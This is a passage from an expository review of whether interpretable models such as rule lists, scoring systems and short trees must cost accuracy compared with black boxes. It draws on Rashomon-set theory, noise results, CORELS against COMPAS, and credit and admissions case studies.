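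Crook and colleagues also defend incomplete explanations, since people tend to prefer a few relevant causes to a full list. A saliency map showing that a network relies on the background of an image is enough to reveal a fault. But they concede that saliency maps can miss less important features, which could include evidence of bias against a protected group. A lender that needs to rule out discrimination therefore needs more than a saliency map.

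*Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (2026) describes a way to turn a black box's explanations into a predictor. The drop in performance from the black box to this predictor measures what the explanations fail to capture, and it was small on the datasets in the study. The black box had an AUC of 0.917, compared with 0.900 for a generalized additive model (GAM), an interpretable model that adds up one curve per input. Out of every 1,000 pairs of a positive and a negative case, the black box therefore ranked about 17 more correctly than the GAM.

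This responds directly to Rudin by reporting that the interpretable model performed worse and suggesting that explanations can preserve most of what the black box does. It doesn't settle the matter, because a different interpretable model might have closed the gap, and an explanation can predict well while using the wrong variables, as in the COMPAS case.

The researchers also ran into a bug while using LIME, the 2016 method by Ribeiro and colleagues that DARPA had given as its example of model induction. Reading LIME's output in the most obvious way reversed every explanation. If the lender made this mistake with its forest, it would tell applicants that more debt made them safer borrowers, and it might never notice the error without an automatic check. The researchers caught the bug during development and added such a check, which runs LIME on a model whose prediction is known to rise with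 one input and confirms that the explanation points the same way.

Rudin's side seems to have persuaded many researchers. *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* (2025) describes "a profound degree of pessimism" about these methods, in medicine and beyond. But *Explainability Is in the Mind of the Beholder* (2021) points out that adding explanations afterwards is the only option for an old system or one that people can't access. If the lender bought its forest from another company and can't replace it, an imperfect explanation may be better than none.

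### "Necessarily" and "some"

The two sides disagree less about the claim about a task than their language suggests. In a heading in both papers, Rudin calls it a myth that there is "necessarily" a trade-off. Crook and colleagues define the trade-off as holding for "some real-world tasks". Both can be right, and neither contradicts DARPA's statement that the best-performing methods are "often" the least explainable.

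The critics do dispute how common the exceptions are. Rudin says she has never found a high-stakes problem that required a complete black box, despite working on many in healthcare, criminal justice, energy and finance. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021), which she later wrote with several colleagues, says more generally that black boxes are usually no more accurate than a well-designed interpretable model. Her theoretical reason is that if many models perform well on a dataset, at least one of them is probably simple.

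Crook and colleagues reply that some tasks contain "hidden patterns", meaning complicated combinations of inputs that people can't easily describe. Researchers spent decades designing features by hand for images and language, and deep learning then did much better by learning its own. People know what a cat looks like, but they find it very hard to describe one in terms of pixels. Rudin answers that if a pattern is important enough to help a black box, an interpretable model might find it too, though she admits that this depends on the researcher's skill.

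The history supports Crook and colleagues on images and speech. Even Rudin, when she wrote in 2018 that simple and complex models often perform about equally, made an exception for image processing, speech and some language tasks. This is also the best defence of DARPA, which was working on video and drone problems, but it doesn't justify applying the chart to loan records.

Even where an equally accurate interpretable model exists, someone has to find it. *Towards Compositional Interpretability for XAI* (2024) accepts most of Rudin's argument but says that tailoring a model to one problem takes time, effort and expert knowledge. Rudin agrees that the effort can be significant and thinks it is worth making when a flawed model could do serious harm. A lender with two analysts may still have to choose between using a random forest this month and waiting until next year for a good scoring system.

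Others think that requiring explanations could also reduce accuracy. *Meaningful XAI Based on User-Centric Design Methodology* (2023) warns that such a requirement could force governments and companies to use rule-based models even when machine learning models perform better, and that they might then catch less fraud. This worry is reasonable if those models really do perform better, which Rudin disputes.

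Rudin proposes that organisations be required to report how accurate interpretable models are on the same problem when they introduce a black box for high-stakes decisions. The lender would then have to build the scoring system before it could claim that it needed the forest.

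## Must a restriction to interpretable models cost accuracy?

A short argument supports the trade-off. The interpretable models are a subset of all models, and the best member of a subset can't be better than the best member of the whole set:

lowest error among all models ≤ lowest error among interpretable models.

A single decision tree is a random forest with one tree, so the best possible forest must be at least as accurate as the best possible tree. In *Enforcing Interpretability and its Statistical Impacts*, Dziugaite, Ben-David and Roy (2020) reprinted the DARPA chart on the first page and used this inequality as a starting point for a formal study of how much accuracy is lost by requiring interpretability.

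The inequality is true, but it is weaker than what the chart shows, because it allows a tie. It also compares the best possible model of each kind. The lender will never have either of these, only whatever model its software can find using 1,000 old loans.

Dziugaite and colleagues leave interpretability undefined and assume only that somebody can decide whether each model is interpretable. The test might be that a tree has at most ten splits, or that a simple model can approximate the black box well, which Rudin would not accept as interpretability. Their analysis works with either test, provided people choose the test without looking at the training data. If the lender's loan officers vetoed models after seeing what each one had learned from the records, the analysis would not apply.

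### Where a model's errors come from

A trained model makes errors on new cases for several reasons. Some error is unavoidable, as when a borrower defaults after an illness that nothing in the records could have predicted. Approximation error is the additional error that the best model in the chosen class would make. Estimation error arises because limited data can make a worse model in the class look like the best one. Optimisation error arises when the software fails to find the model that fits the data best.

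Dziugaite and colleagues count unavoidable error as approximation error and treat optimisation in a separate sum, but the trade-off is easier to see with all the parts in one table. Suppose the lender compares random forests with decision trees of up to ten splits. It fits the short tree twice, first with a program that searches for the best tree overall and then with CART, which picks one split at a time. The figures are invented and show percentages of new loans.

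| Source of error | Forest | Short tree, full search | Short tree, CART |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unavoidable | 5.0 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| Approximation | 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Estimation | 3.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Optimisation | 0.0 | 0.0 | 1.5 |
| Total | 8.5 | 7.5 | 9.0 |

The best possible short tree is one point less accurate than the best possible forest, which is consistent with the subset argument. But the lender can choose among far more forests than short trees, so the forest it picks is more likely to fit chance patterns in its records. This lowers the forest's accuracy by two points more than the short tree's, so the short tree ends up one point more accurate. With CART, the lender would find the short tree less accurate than the forest and might blame interpretability, when the cause was CART's search.

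The amount of data matters too. In the standard theory, the worst-case estimation error is roughly proportional to

√(capacity of the class ÷ number of training cases).

The usual measure of capacity is the VC dimension, the largest number of cases that models in the class can label in every possible way. For example, a class might contain every rule that predicts default for borrowers whose income is below some cutoff. These rules can label one loan either way, but no cutoff predicts repayment for the poorer of two borrowers and default for the richer one, so the VC dimension is 1. A restricted class never has a higher VC dimension than the class that contains it.

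If estimation error follows this formula, it halves each time the number of loans quadruples, while approximation error stays the same. The lender's totals would change like this:

| Loans in the records | Forest | Short tree, full search |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 8.50 | 7.50 |
| 4,000 | 7.00 | 7.00 |
| 16,000 | 6.25 | 6.75 |

So the same restriction helps a small lender and harms a large one. With unlimited data, the forest would be more accurate by the full point of approximation error. This is why Dziugaite and colleagues conclude that almost any relationship between accuracy and interpretability is possible.

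The formula describes a worst case, and a complex class can do much better on particular data, especially if its best model makes almost no errors, as a deep network might on the insurer's roof photographs. Estimation error may then fall in inverse proportion to the number of cases instead of its square root, so four times as many photographs would cut it to a quarter instead of half. It doesn't fall this fast for a restricted class whose best model still makes many errors. By using such a class, the insurer could therefore increase approximation error while reducing estimation error little or not at all.

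### A readable rule can be harder to find

Interpretability can also be expensive when the restricted class contains a perfect model. Dziugaite and colleagues give an example from the theory of learning. Suppose the right rule for the lender has this form, where each letter is a yes-or-no condition:

refuse if (A and B) or (C and D) or (E and F).

A loan officer could easily use a rule of this form. But if a widely held conjecture in computer science is true, no program that must give its answer in this form can reliably learn such rules in a reasonable time when there are many inputs.

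The rule has a longer equivalent, which an applicant meets exactly when "A or C or E" is true, "A or C or F" is true, and so on through all eight ways of taking one letter from each pair of brackets. A program can learn this version quickly by treating every possible triplet of conditions as a new input. With 20 yes-or-no inputs there are 40 possible conditions, since each input can be true or false, and 40³ = 64,000 triplets. The program may return a list of triplets that people would find hard to read.

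The longer form also needs more data, because the number of examples required grows with the cube of the number of inputs, not in proportion to it. The lender would get a faster search but would need more data and end up with a less readable model. This is a worst-case result, so searching for the shorter form may not be slow on the lender's own records. But it does show that an accurate interpretable model can be hard to find even when it is known to exist.

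### Many good models

In her 2019 article, Rudin argues on theoretical grounds that a limited set of data often leaves many models about equally accurate, and that if these models are numerous and varied enough, at least one is probably interpretable. She doesn't claim that nature is simple.

The collection of good models is called the Rashomon set. Breiman took the name from Kurosawa's 1950 film, in which four characters give different accounts of the same crimes. Semenova, Rudin and Parr (2019), in *A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes*, later retitled *On the Existence of Simpler Machine Learning Models*, define it for a class of models F and a margin θ (theta):

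Rashomon set = all models f in F with error(f) ≤ error(best model in F) + θ.

Here "error" means error on the training data. If the lender's best model gets 7% of its records wrong and θ is one percentage point, the Rashomon set contains every model in the class that gets 8% or less wrong. The Rashomon ratio is the share of the class that belongs to this set:

Rashomon ratio = size of the Rashomon set ÷ size of F.

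According to *Disciplining Deliberation* (2024), a task involves a trade-off between accuracy and interpretability when none of the accurate models for it is interpretable. This depends partly on θ, the amount of error tolerated, so a lender that can accept an extra point of error may face no trade-off where a stricter lender would.

Few people can measure a Rashomon set directly, so Rudin suggests comparing algorithms instead. If forests, neural networks and support vector machines all perform about equally well on a dataset, several good models of very different kinds evidently exist, and an interpretable one may be among them. In an appendix, she applies this reasoning to tables with meaningful columns, where she says no algorithm clearly dominates.

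The weak point is the word "probably". The lender could train a million good forests on different random samples, but every one would still be a forest. A large Rashomon set helps only if simple models are spread widely enough that some fall inside it.

### What the theorems assume

Semenova and colleagues tried to establish when that happens. Their most useful theorem has two main assumptions. Every model in the Rashomon set must have a simple model close to it, and a small change to a model must produce only a small change in its loss (the penalty for its errors). If both hold and the Rashomon set is wide enough, it must contain simple models. The minimum number of simple models rises with the number of widely separated models in the set.

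Scoring systems show why the width of the set of good models matters. Suppose a linear model gives a missed payment a weight of 2.1, a new job 0.9 and large debts 3.2. Rounding these to 2, 1 and 3 turns the model into a scoring system. If every model with weights within 0.2 of the originals is also good, so is the rounded one. If the weights have to be right to within 0.05, rounding may ruin the model.

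The theorem doesn't apply if the simple models cluster in one part of the class, far from the good ones. This is a real possibility for the insurer, because there may be no scoring system on individual pixels that is nearly as accurate as a good image classifier. Semenova and colleagues acknowledge that most of their conditions are hard to verify for the range of methods and data that people use in practice.

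Another of their theorems assumes that the simple class contains at least one model whose error on new cases is within a margin γ (gamma) of the best complex model's. It then shows that the best simple model on the training data will have a training error close to the lowest true error in the complex class. For error rates, with n training cases and a 5% chance of failure, the upper limit is

training error of the simple model ≤ best true error in the complex class + γ + √(ln 20 ÷ 2n).

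With 1,000 loans, the last term is about 3.9 percentage points, larger than any difference in the lender's tables. With 100,000 loans, it falls to 0.4 points. The bigger problem is that the theorem assumes a good simple model exists, which is most of what the lender wants to know and which nobody can check without knowing the error on new cases.

The researchers estimated how often the assumption might hold by supposing that the simple class was chosen at random from the complex one. If a share r of the complex models are good, the chance that none of k random picks is good is about (1 − r)ᵏ. With 100,000 complex models, 526 picks are enough for the guarantee to hold with 99% probability if 1% of the models are good, and 5,156 are needed if only 0.1% are.

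Real Rashomon ratios are far smaller. Semenova and colleagues estimated them for decision trees of depth seven on 38 public datasets, most with 15 to 25 features. The ratios they call large were around 10⁻³⁷ per cent, and the small ones were 10⁻⁴⁰ per cent or less. They are this small partly because a full tree of this depth has 128 leaves, and there are about 3 × 10³⁸ ways to label them "repays" or "defaults", nearly all of them absurd. With ratios like these, random picks would almost never include a good model. So if simple models do well in practice, they must be much more likely than random picks to include a good one, which the random-choice theorem can't show.

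The experiments give better support. On each dataset the researchers ran logistic regression, CART, random forests, boosted trees and support vector machines. Where the Rashomon ratio was large, all five had similar accuracy, within about five percentage points, and did nearly as well on new cases as in training. The algorithms sometimes also performed alike when the measured ratio was small, so similar performance didn't imply a large ratio.

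Five points is a generous definition of "similar", and the researchers also set θ at five points. If the lender's best model has an error rate of 7.5%, its Rashomon set includes any model with an error rate below 12.5%. A rule that predicts repayment for everybody has an error rate of 10%, so it would count as a good model. The researchers report that other values of θ gave similar results, but a lender deciding whether to give up its forest would want a much smaller margin.

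Their practical advice still holds despite this objection. The lender can quickly run several standard algorithms before starting the slow search for the best interpretable model. If the algorithms perform alike, the lender has some reason to think the search is worthwhile.

### Why noisy outcomes favour simple models

In *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise* (2023), Semenova, Chen and colleagues attribute the large Rashomon sets of so many datasets to randomness in the outcomes. Whether a borrower defaults depends partly on future layoffs, illnesses and divorces, and clerks also record some outcomes wrongly. The paper cites estimates that 8% to 38.5% of the labels in real datasets are noisy.

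If 50 borrowers each have a 10% risk of default, five will default on average, but any number from one to nine would be unremarkable. A forest that separates a group with eight defaults from a group with three may have found a real difference in risk, or the gap may be due to chance. A complex model is useful because it can pick up small differences, but noise makes those differences hard to trust.

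Semenova and colleagues break the explanation into steps. The first is a theorem about variance. Suppose a model is wrong with probability e, and someone flips each recorded outcome with probability ρ (rho). Its measured error becomes

ρ + (1 − 2ρ) × e.

If 10% of the outcomes were flipped, a model with a 5% error rate would appear to have a 14% error rate. The variance of its errors, which is the error rate times one minus the error rate, would rise from 0.048 to 0.120.

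In the second step, they derive an upper limit on how much worse a good model can do on new cases than in training. The main term in this limit is proportional to the square root of the variance, so in the example it would grow by about 60%. This makes worse performance on new cases plausible but doesn't prove it, because a higher limit doesn't mean that the actual drop in performance is larger.

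In the third step, analysts respond by comparing models on data held back from training, finding that the complex ones do badly, and choosing simpler ones. The researchers imitated this on four datasets by adding noise and using held-back data to choose the depth of a CART tree. The best depth fell as the noise increased, as did the best number of trees in a similar test with boosted trees.

For the last step, they prove that the Rashomon ratio is larger for shallow decision trees than for deep ones, under assumptions about the quality of the features and leaves. As trees get deeper, the number of bad trees grows faster than the number of good ones. The ratio also fell as trees or linear models became more complex in calculations on 19 datasets. By the earlier Rashomon argument, a larger ratio in the simpler class suggests that an even simpler model might do well.

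The formula for flipped outcomes also implies that noise narrows the accuracy gap in the subset argument. If the best forest has a true error of 5.5% and the best short tree has one of 6.5%, flipping 10% of the outcomes raises their measured errors to 14.4% and 15.2%. The gap shrinks from 1 percentage point to 0.8, and with 25% of outcomes flipped it would be only 0.5. This kind of noise therefore reduces the accuracy the lender loses by using a simple class, and the variance it adds tends to increase the benefit of using one.

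The researchers propose a more direct route as well. They measure how often pairs of good models disagree, counting models that make identical predictions only once. For a best error e and a margin θ, the average disagreement can be no higher than

2(e + θ)(1 − e − θ) + 2θ.

With θ at one percentage point, this limit is 13% when the best error is 5%, and 27.5% when the best error is 14%. Noise thus allows a more varied set of good models. When the researchers flipped up to 25% of the outcomes in each of 12 datasets, the number of good trees rose on average with the noise. Disagreement rose on most of the datasets but stayed about the same on two, perhaps because those were already noisy.

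Semenova and colleagues state that the evidence linking noise to large Rashomon sets is mostly experimental. They have proved that the upper limit on disagreement rises with noise, but not that disagreement itself does. They prove the link directly for ridge regression, a form of linear regression that penalises large weights, but with noise in the inputs rather than the outcomes. Their conclusion that high-stakes users of black boxes rely on a "false premise" about accuracy is therefore too strong, because the results explain why such users may gain nothing from a black box without showing that this is the case.

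What counts as noise also depends on what the lender records. If it starts collecting daily bank balances, some defaults that looked random will become predictable, perhaps through patterns that a forest can capture but that are too complicated for a ten-split tree.

### Can the trade-off and the Rashomon effect coexist?

Breiman believed that many datasets have a large number of good models, and also that accuracy generally requires complexity. In her 2025 paper on his work, Rudin argues that these two beliefs conflict. If the outcomes are noisy enough to produce many good models, and a simpler class can represent the complex models well enough, the trade-off between accuracy and simplicity disappears.

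The conclusion follows, but it depends mainly on the second condition. Noise can't enable a scoring system based on pixels to recognise a damaged roof. The condition is more reasonable for the loan records, where rounding the weights of a linear model might barely change its predictions.

*Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (2024) gives the same account of how noise leads to simplicity and makes a more cautious claim about how widely it applies. Most real tabular datasets seem to have many good models, but cases with very few are easy to construct.

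One such case is an outcome that depends only on whether the number of "yes" answers to ten questions is even. If the answers are independent and equally likely to be yes or no, a tree that uses only nine of the questions does no better than a coin toss, and a perfect tree needs 1,024 leaves. There is no noise, and almost every small change to the perfect tree makes it worse. The trade-off is therefore severe among decision trees, even though a person can state the rule in one sentence. It comes from insisting on a tree, and would disappear if the analyst thought of counting the "yes" answers.

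### A theorem that simple models can always be improved

*Simplicity Creates Inequity* (Kleinberg and Mullainathan, 2018) proves that for every simple model of a certain kind, some more complex model is both more accurate and fairer to a disadvantaged group. This result seems to contradict the work on noise.

By a simple model, they mean one that sorts people into cells by fixing the values of some inputs and ignoring the rest, and then gives everyone in a cell the same average score. The lender's three-question tree does this. One of its cells contains 100 people who missed a payment and have smaller debts, with an average risk of 20%. Suppose that the tree ignores savings, which matter a lot, and that the applicants in this cell come from two districts:

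| District | With savings (10% risk) | Without savings (30% risk) | Average risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Richer | 40 | 20 | 16.7% |
| Poorer | 10 | 30 | 25.0% |

If the lender has money for only ten loans in this cell, the tree gives it no basis for choosing among the applicants. If it picked at random, it would lend to about four people from the poorer district and expect two defaults. If it instead moved the ten savers from the poorer district into their own cell and lent to them first, all ten loans would go to that district and it would expect one default.

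Kleinberg and Mullainathan show that an improvement like this is always possible under three assumptions: group membership does not affect anyone's true risk once the other inputs are known, the disadvantaged group is steadily rarer among better-qualified applicants, and no two sets of applicants have the same average by coincidence. The new model is then at least as good on both measures at every acceptance rate, and better on both for at least one.

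Their second result is that simplifying a model can create a reason to discriminate. A lender that knows everyone's savings learns nothing more from the district, but one that ignores savings can predict better by using the district, as the last column of the table shows. It will then rank people from the poorer district lower, including those with savings.

The theorem is limited as evidence about accuracy because it assumes that the true risk is known for every combination of inputs. Twenty yes-or-no inputs have more than a million combinations, and the lender has 1,000 loans from which to estimate their risks. The theorem therefore covers approximation error but not estimation error, where simple models have their advantage. It is a stricter version of the subset argument, in which the assumption about coincidences rules out a tie. It also doesn't establish how large the improvement is,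 and it doesn't directly cover scoring systems, because applicants can reach the same total through different answers.

The point about fairness is harder to dismiss, because simplifying a model can harm applicants whose strengths lie in the inputs it drops. This can happen even if interpretable models make bias easier to find, which is a common reason for favouring them and one of the advantages Rudin lists. A loan officer who reads the three-question tree can at least see that it ignores savings and ask for a fourth question about them.

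### When the gap disappears

The lender loses no accuracy by restricting itself to interpretable models if

extra approximation error + extra optimisation error ≤ saving in estimation error.

For a simple model to be as accurate as a complex one on a real dataset, the columns usually have to contain the important patterns in a form the simple model can use. Any patterns that only a complex model could represent must be either weak or too hard to learn reliably from the available data. Noisy outcomes and small datasets make these patterns harder to learn. Someone also has to be able to find the good simple model.

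Noise and small samples matter less as the data grow. A bank with ten million loans could estimate even a forest quite precisely, so restricting it to interpretable models would lower accuracy unless one of them was about as accurate as the best model of any kind. Such a model may exist for loan records, but neither the Rashomon theorems nor the noise results guarantee it.

A lender can get some idea of whether more data would favour the forest by training both models on 250, 500 and then all 1,000 of its loans, and testing them each time on the same separate set of loans. If the forest improves faster than the short tree as the data grow, a tie at 1,000 loans may not last, and the lender should repeat the comparison when it has more records. If both have stopped improving and are equally accurate, more loans of the same kind are unlikely to give the forest an advantage.

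## Can short rules and point scores match complex models in criminal justice and credit?

In the best-known test of a very short model, a handful of rules was about as accurate as COMPAS, a commercial risk score, at predicting which defendants in Broward County, Florida, would face new charges. The rules came from CORELS, a program designed to find the best possible rule list for a dataset and prove that no better one exists. Angelino, Larus-Stone and colleagues, including Rudin, presented it in *Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data* (2017).

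### How CORELS finds the best list

CORELS chooses the rule list with the lowest score, which is the sum Rudin favours: error rate + λ × number of rules. The "otherwise" line at the end doesn't count as a rule. With λ at 0.01, a four-rule list that gets 33% of the training cases wrong ties with a two-rule list that gets 35% wrong, since both score 0.37.

For Broward County, the researchers turned six facts about each defendant into 13 yes-or-no features, then combined these into about 122 conditions that the rules could use, such as "aged 18 to 20 and male". There are about 1.8 million ways to pick and order three of these conditions, and 25 billion for five, so trying every possible list would soon take too long.

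CORELS instead builds lists from the top, one rule at a time. The first rule that applies to a case settles the prediction, so later rules can't undo a mistake that earlier ones have made. This puts a floor under the score of every list that starts the same way:

final score ≥ share of cases already misclassified + λ × number of rules so far.

Suppose the best complete list so far scores 0.36, and CORELS tries two opening rules that already get 35% of the cases wrong. With λ at 0.01, every list that opens with those rules must score at least 0.37. CORELS can therefore discard about 1.7 million lists of up to five rules without checking them.

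Other bounds shorten the search further. If λ is 0.01, a rule that decides fewer than 1% of the cases can't be in the best list, because deleting it would lower the penalty by more than it could raise the error rate. If two openings use the same conditions in a different order, CORELS keeps only the better one. If two defendants have identical features but different outcomes, every list must get one of them wrong, so CORELS can count that error in advance.

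When there is nothing left to search, the best list found is optimal. Proving this usually takes much longer than finding the list. On data about police stops in New York, with λ at 0.01, CORELS found the best list in less than a hundredth of a second and needed 70 seconds to prove it was optimal. With λ at 0.0025, longer lists became worth considering, and the whole run took about 27 minutes.

CART builds its tree greedily, choosing one question at a time, so it can miss two questions that are useful only together. It also doesn't measure how far its tree is from the best one. CORELS does measure this for its rule lists, but its proof covers only lists made from the conditions it was given, and only the training data, so the list it finds may not be the best one for future defendants.

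CORELS also counts all mistakes equally, which is a problem when one outcome is rare. Given only the four groups in the lender's small tree, it would return a list with no rules and predict "repays" for everybody. Angelino and colleagues had a similar problem with the New York data, where police found weapons in only 3% to 5% of searches, so they resampled the training data to make the outcomes more balanced.

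### A few rules against COMPAS

The Broward County data cover 6,907 people who received a COMPAS score before trial in 2013 or 2014. Within two years, 46% of them faced a new charge. One of the lists that CORELS found works like this:

- If the defendant is a man aged 18 to 20, predict a new charge.
- Otherwise, if the defendant is 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences, predict a new charge.
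- Otherwise, if the defendant has more than three prior offences, predict a new charge.
- Otherwise, predict no new charge.

COMPAS starts from a questionnaire of 137 items. According to *Understanding risk with FOTRES?*, these include whether the defendant's parents ever went to jail and how many of the defendant's friends take illegal drugs. COMPAS produces a score from 1 to 10, where 1 to 4 means low risk, 5 to 7 medium and 8 to 10 high. Angelino and colleagues treated a medium or high score as a prediction of a new charge.

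The researchers divided the defendants into ten groups and tested CORELS on each group after training it on the other nine. The ten resulting lists, all very similar to the one above, were right 66.5% of the time on average, and COMPAS was right 66.0% of the time. The difference is three or four people in a test group of about 690. Neither result is impressive, since predicting no new charge for everybody would be right 54% of the time. When the researchers allowed CORELS to use only age and prior offences, it produced the same two-rule list every time, which was again about as accurate as COMPAS.

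In *The Accuracy, Fairness, and Limits of Predicting Recidivism*, Dressel and Farid (2018) similarly found that a different kind of model, a linear one with two inputs, was "nearly equivalent" to COMPAS. They also showed 400 people recruited online short descriptions of real defendants and asked who would reoffend. Lin, Jung and colleagues (2020) report in *The Limits of Human Predictions of Recidivism* that these people were right 62% of the time, compared with 65% for COMPAS.

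These results give courts good reason to question whether COMPAS is worth its licence fee. They are weak evidence about complex models, because COMPAS is a black box due to secrecy, not complexity. Rudin herself writes that experts designed it without any standard machine learning algorithm.

Even the contrast between three inputs and 137 may be misleading. Equivant, which sells COMPAS, objected in its *Official Response to Science Advances* that most of the 137 items measure a defendant's needs and play no part in the risk score. The company has an interest in saying this, and outsiders can't easily check a secret formula. But the claim is plausible, since COMPAS also helps officials plan rehabilitation and treatment. If the claim is true, the risk formula that the researchers matched may itself be fairly short.

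The comparison also favours CORELS because it learned from other Broward County defendants, whereas experts designed COMPAS for use in many places. equivant complained that Dressel and Farid, too, had no independent sample to validate their results.

### The same defendants, with boosted trees

Angelino and colleagues compared methods more directly by running eight other algorithms on the Broward County data. These included random forests and AdaBoost, an early boosting method that trains each new model with more weight on the cases that previous models got wrong. They found no statistically significant differences in accuracy. The results varied much more between test groups than between algorithms.

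This is better evidence than the match with COMPAS, because a forest or a boosted model is too large for a person to follow. But the test was unlikely to reveal any advantage these models had. The researchers left them on their default settings and gave them the 13 yes-or-no features, which put everybody with more than three prior offences in the same category, so a forest couldn't learn that 14 prior offences are worse than four.

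The test might also have missed an advantage of one percentage point for boosted trees. The accuracy of the CORELS lists had a standard deviation of 1.8 points across the ten groups, so their average is uncertain by roughly 0.6 points (1.8 ÷ √10).

CART also did about as well as the others. Its greedy search seems to have reduced accuracy little or not at all on these data, though Rudin's objection to judging interpretable models by a program from 1984 is reasonable in general. CORELS added a short list and a proof that it was optimal.

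The models differed more on a New York dataset of 29,595 stops in which police had searched someone for a weapon. Logistic regression, support vector machines and AdaBoost identified the largest shares of the people who had weapons, but also produced the most false alarms. CORELS identified an intermediate share with relatively few false alarms. The best model depends on how many needless searches a city will accept to find one more weapon, so a single accuracy figure isn't enough to choose one.

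A short list of rules does not guarantee fairness. CORELS and COMPAS both wrongly predicted new charges more often for black defendants than for white ones. Because the CORELS lists use only age, sex and prior offences, a reader can see a likely reason. Black defendants in the data tended to be younger and had an average of 4.4 previous crimes, compared with 2.6 for white defendants. People can argue about whether a court should use prior offences this way, which is much harder to do with a secret score.

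All these accuracy figures measure how well a model predicts new charges, which are not the same as new crimes. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink*, which uses records of 25,918 felony arrests, treats later arrests as a stand-in for offences that nobody observes directly. If police patrol one district more heavily, a model that knows where people live may predict arrests better without predicting crime any better. Some of a more complex model's extra accuracy could therefore be of no use to a court.

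### Point scores

A scoring system is often easier to use than a rule list, because people only have to add. Angelino and colleagues compared CORELS with a scoring system that Goel and colleagues had made for New York police. Goel's team began with a regression on 7,705 variables, cut these to 98, kept the three with the largest weights and rounded those weights to whole numbers. A suspicious object was worth three points, and a suspicious bulge and the sights and sounds of criminal activity were worth one point each. Officers would search anyone whose total reached a chosen threshold.

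With a threshold of one point, officers would have searched people in more than 30% of the stops in the data. With the best CORELS list, they would have found a similar share of the weapons by searching people in well under 25% of the stops. This doesn't show that rule lists are better than scoring systems in general, because Goel's team produced its points by dropping variables and rounding, and Rudin says rounding tends to give inaccurate models.

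RiskSLIM, which Ustun and Rudin developed, searches for the whole-number points directly. It minimises

average logistic loss + λ × number of inputs that receive points,

where the points for each input must be a whole number from −10 to 10. Logistic loss penalises a wrong prediction more heavily the more confident it was. The total score then converts to a risk:

risk = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−score)).

In an invented example, a lender might start every applicant at −3, add two points for a missed payment and one for larger debts, and subtract one for two or more years in the job. An applicant with a missed payment, larger debts and less than two years in the job would score 0, for a risk of 50%. Without the missed payment, the score would be −2 and the risk 12%. A loan officer could work out the score in seconds and look up the risk on a card.

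With 20 inputs and 21 possible point values for each, there are about 3 × 10²⁶ scoring systems, so RiskSLIM, like CORELS, has to rule out most of them without trying them. Rudin describes a collaborator who spent months adding, removing and rounding variables by hand before RiskSLIM helped him. Her example of a finished system predicts arrest within three years from five items, each worth 1 or −1. She presents the idea that such systems can match any other model's accuracy as a challenge for researchers, not an established fact.

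### The FICO credit challenge

The lender's problem most resembles one that FICO, the American credit-scoring company, set in a 2018 contest. Entrants received data on about 10,000 credit applicants. According to Rudin, the organisers told them to build a black box that predicted default and then explain it. Her team instead entered an interpretable two-layer additive model, which combined the inputs into several smaller scores and then combined those into a final risk score. The model won the contest's Recognition Prize.

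Rudin has given these figures for the contest:

| Model | Accuracy | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Best black boxes | 73% | 0.80 |
| Rudin's team, two-layer additive model | 73.8% | 0.806 |
| IBM's winning entry, a rule model | 71.8% | 0.62 |

The additive model's lead is too small to show that it was better. Even if all 10,000 applicants had served as test cases, chance alone would make an accuracy of about 73% uncertain by 0.4 percentage points. But if an interpretable model ties with a black box, the lender doesn't need the black box, and Rudin concludes that performance did not differ on these data. Her figures would be more convincing if they came from the organisers, since she was a competitor.

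The IBM result shows how much the choice of measure can matter. Its model was about one percentage point less accurate than the best black boxes, which a lender might accept in return for readable rules, but its AUC was 0.18 lower. One reason may be that a model that outputs only yes or no gives many applicants the same score, so it can't rank them against each other. That would matter little to a lender that only approves or refuses loans, but a lot to one that charges riskier borrowers more.

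However, the AUC of 0.62 is hard to reconcile with the model's accuracy. The AUC of a yes-or-no model is the average of the share of defaulters it catches and the share of repayers it clears. If half the applicants had defaulted, this average would equal the model's accuracy, about 0.72. An AUC of 0.62 would require the model to do much better on one group than the other, and that group to be much larger. Using this figure as evidence against rule models would be unwise without checking how Rudin calculated it.

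### What the best model was worth in Denmark

A study of Danish college admissions did find a cost to using a simpler model, and estimated it in money. Nielsen, Raaschou-Pedersen and colleagues (2025), in *Trading off performance and human oversight in algorithmic policy*, predicted whether admitted students would complete their programmes. They trained their models on 376,802 students from 2006 to 2016 and tested them on 47,404 from 2017. The main versions used only school grades and details of the students' schooling and chosen programmes.

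Two of the models were neural networks that read each student's record as a sequence of events. One was a transformer, the type of network behind large language models, and the other was an LSTM, an older design. The researchers compared them with logistic regression and boosted trees.

Denmark had recently decided to cut university places by about 10%, so the researchers simulated a cut in which each programme turned away the lowest-ranked tenth of its students. They then counted how many of those 4,025 students had actually graduated, since a good ranking would exclude few future graduates.

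| Ranking method | AUC | Graduates turned away |
|---|---|---|
| Current rankings by grade average or human assessment | – | 2,281 |
| Logistic regression | 0.685 | 1,904 |
| Boosted trees | 0.685 | 1,890 |
| LSTM | 0.674 | 1,863 |
| Transformer | 0.696 | 1,768 |

The transformer's AUC was only 0.011 higher than that of logistic regression, but it would have turned away 136 fewer graduates. Nielsen and colleagues estimate that each additional graduate brings the government about $230,000 in taxes, which makes the difference worth about $31 million for each year's intake. This figure is rough and uses a deliberately low estimate of what a degree adds to earnings. Even so, a seemingly trivial gap in AUC can be expensive when a model ranks a whole country's students.

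Boosted trees, the usual alternative to interpretable models on tabular data, offered almost no improvement over logistic regression. They rejected 14 fewer graduates, a difference worth about $3 million by the same calculation.

The transformer's advantage may have come partly from its data. It received every grade along with the course, level and type of exam, while logistic regression and boosted trees received averages and other summaries. When the researchers gave all the models only the grade average and the programme, the transformer scored 0.638 and logistic regression 0.644. The transformer was therefore better only when it had a more detailed record, and the study doesn't show how much of that detail a person could have added to the simpler model as extra columns.

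The study may also understate how much performance is lost by using a model that people can follow as a whole. Nielsen and colleagues call logistic regression inherently interpretable, but their model's inputs included average grades in individual courses and which of more than 1,000 programmes a student had entered. An admissions officer could look up any one weight but hardly keep the whole model in mind. The researchers didn't test a short rule list or a scoring system.

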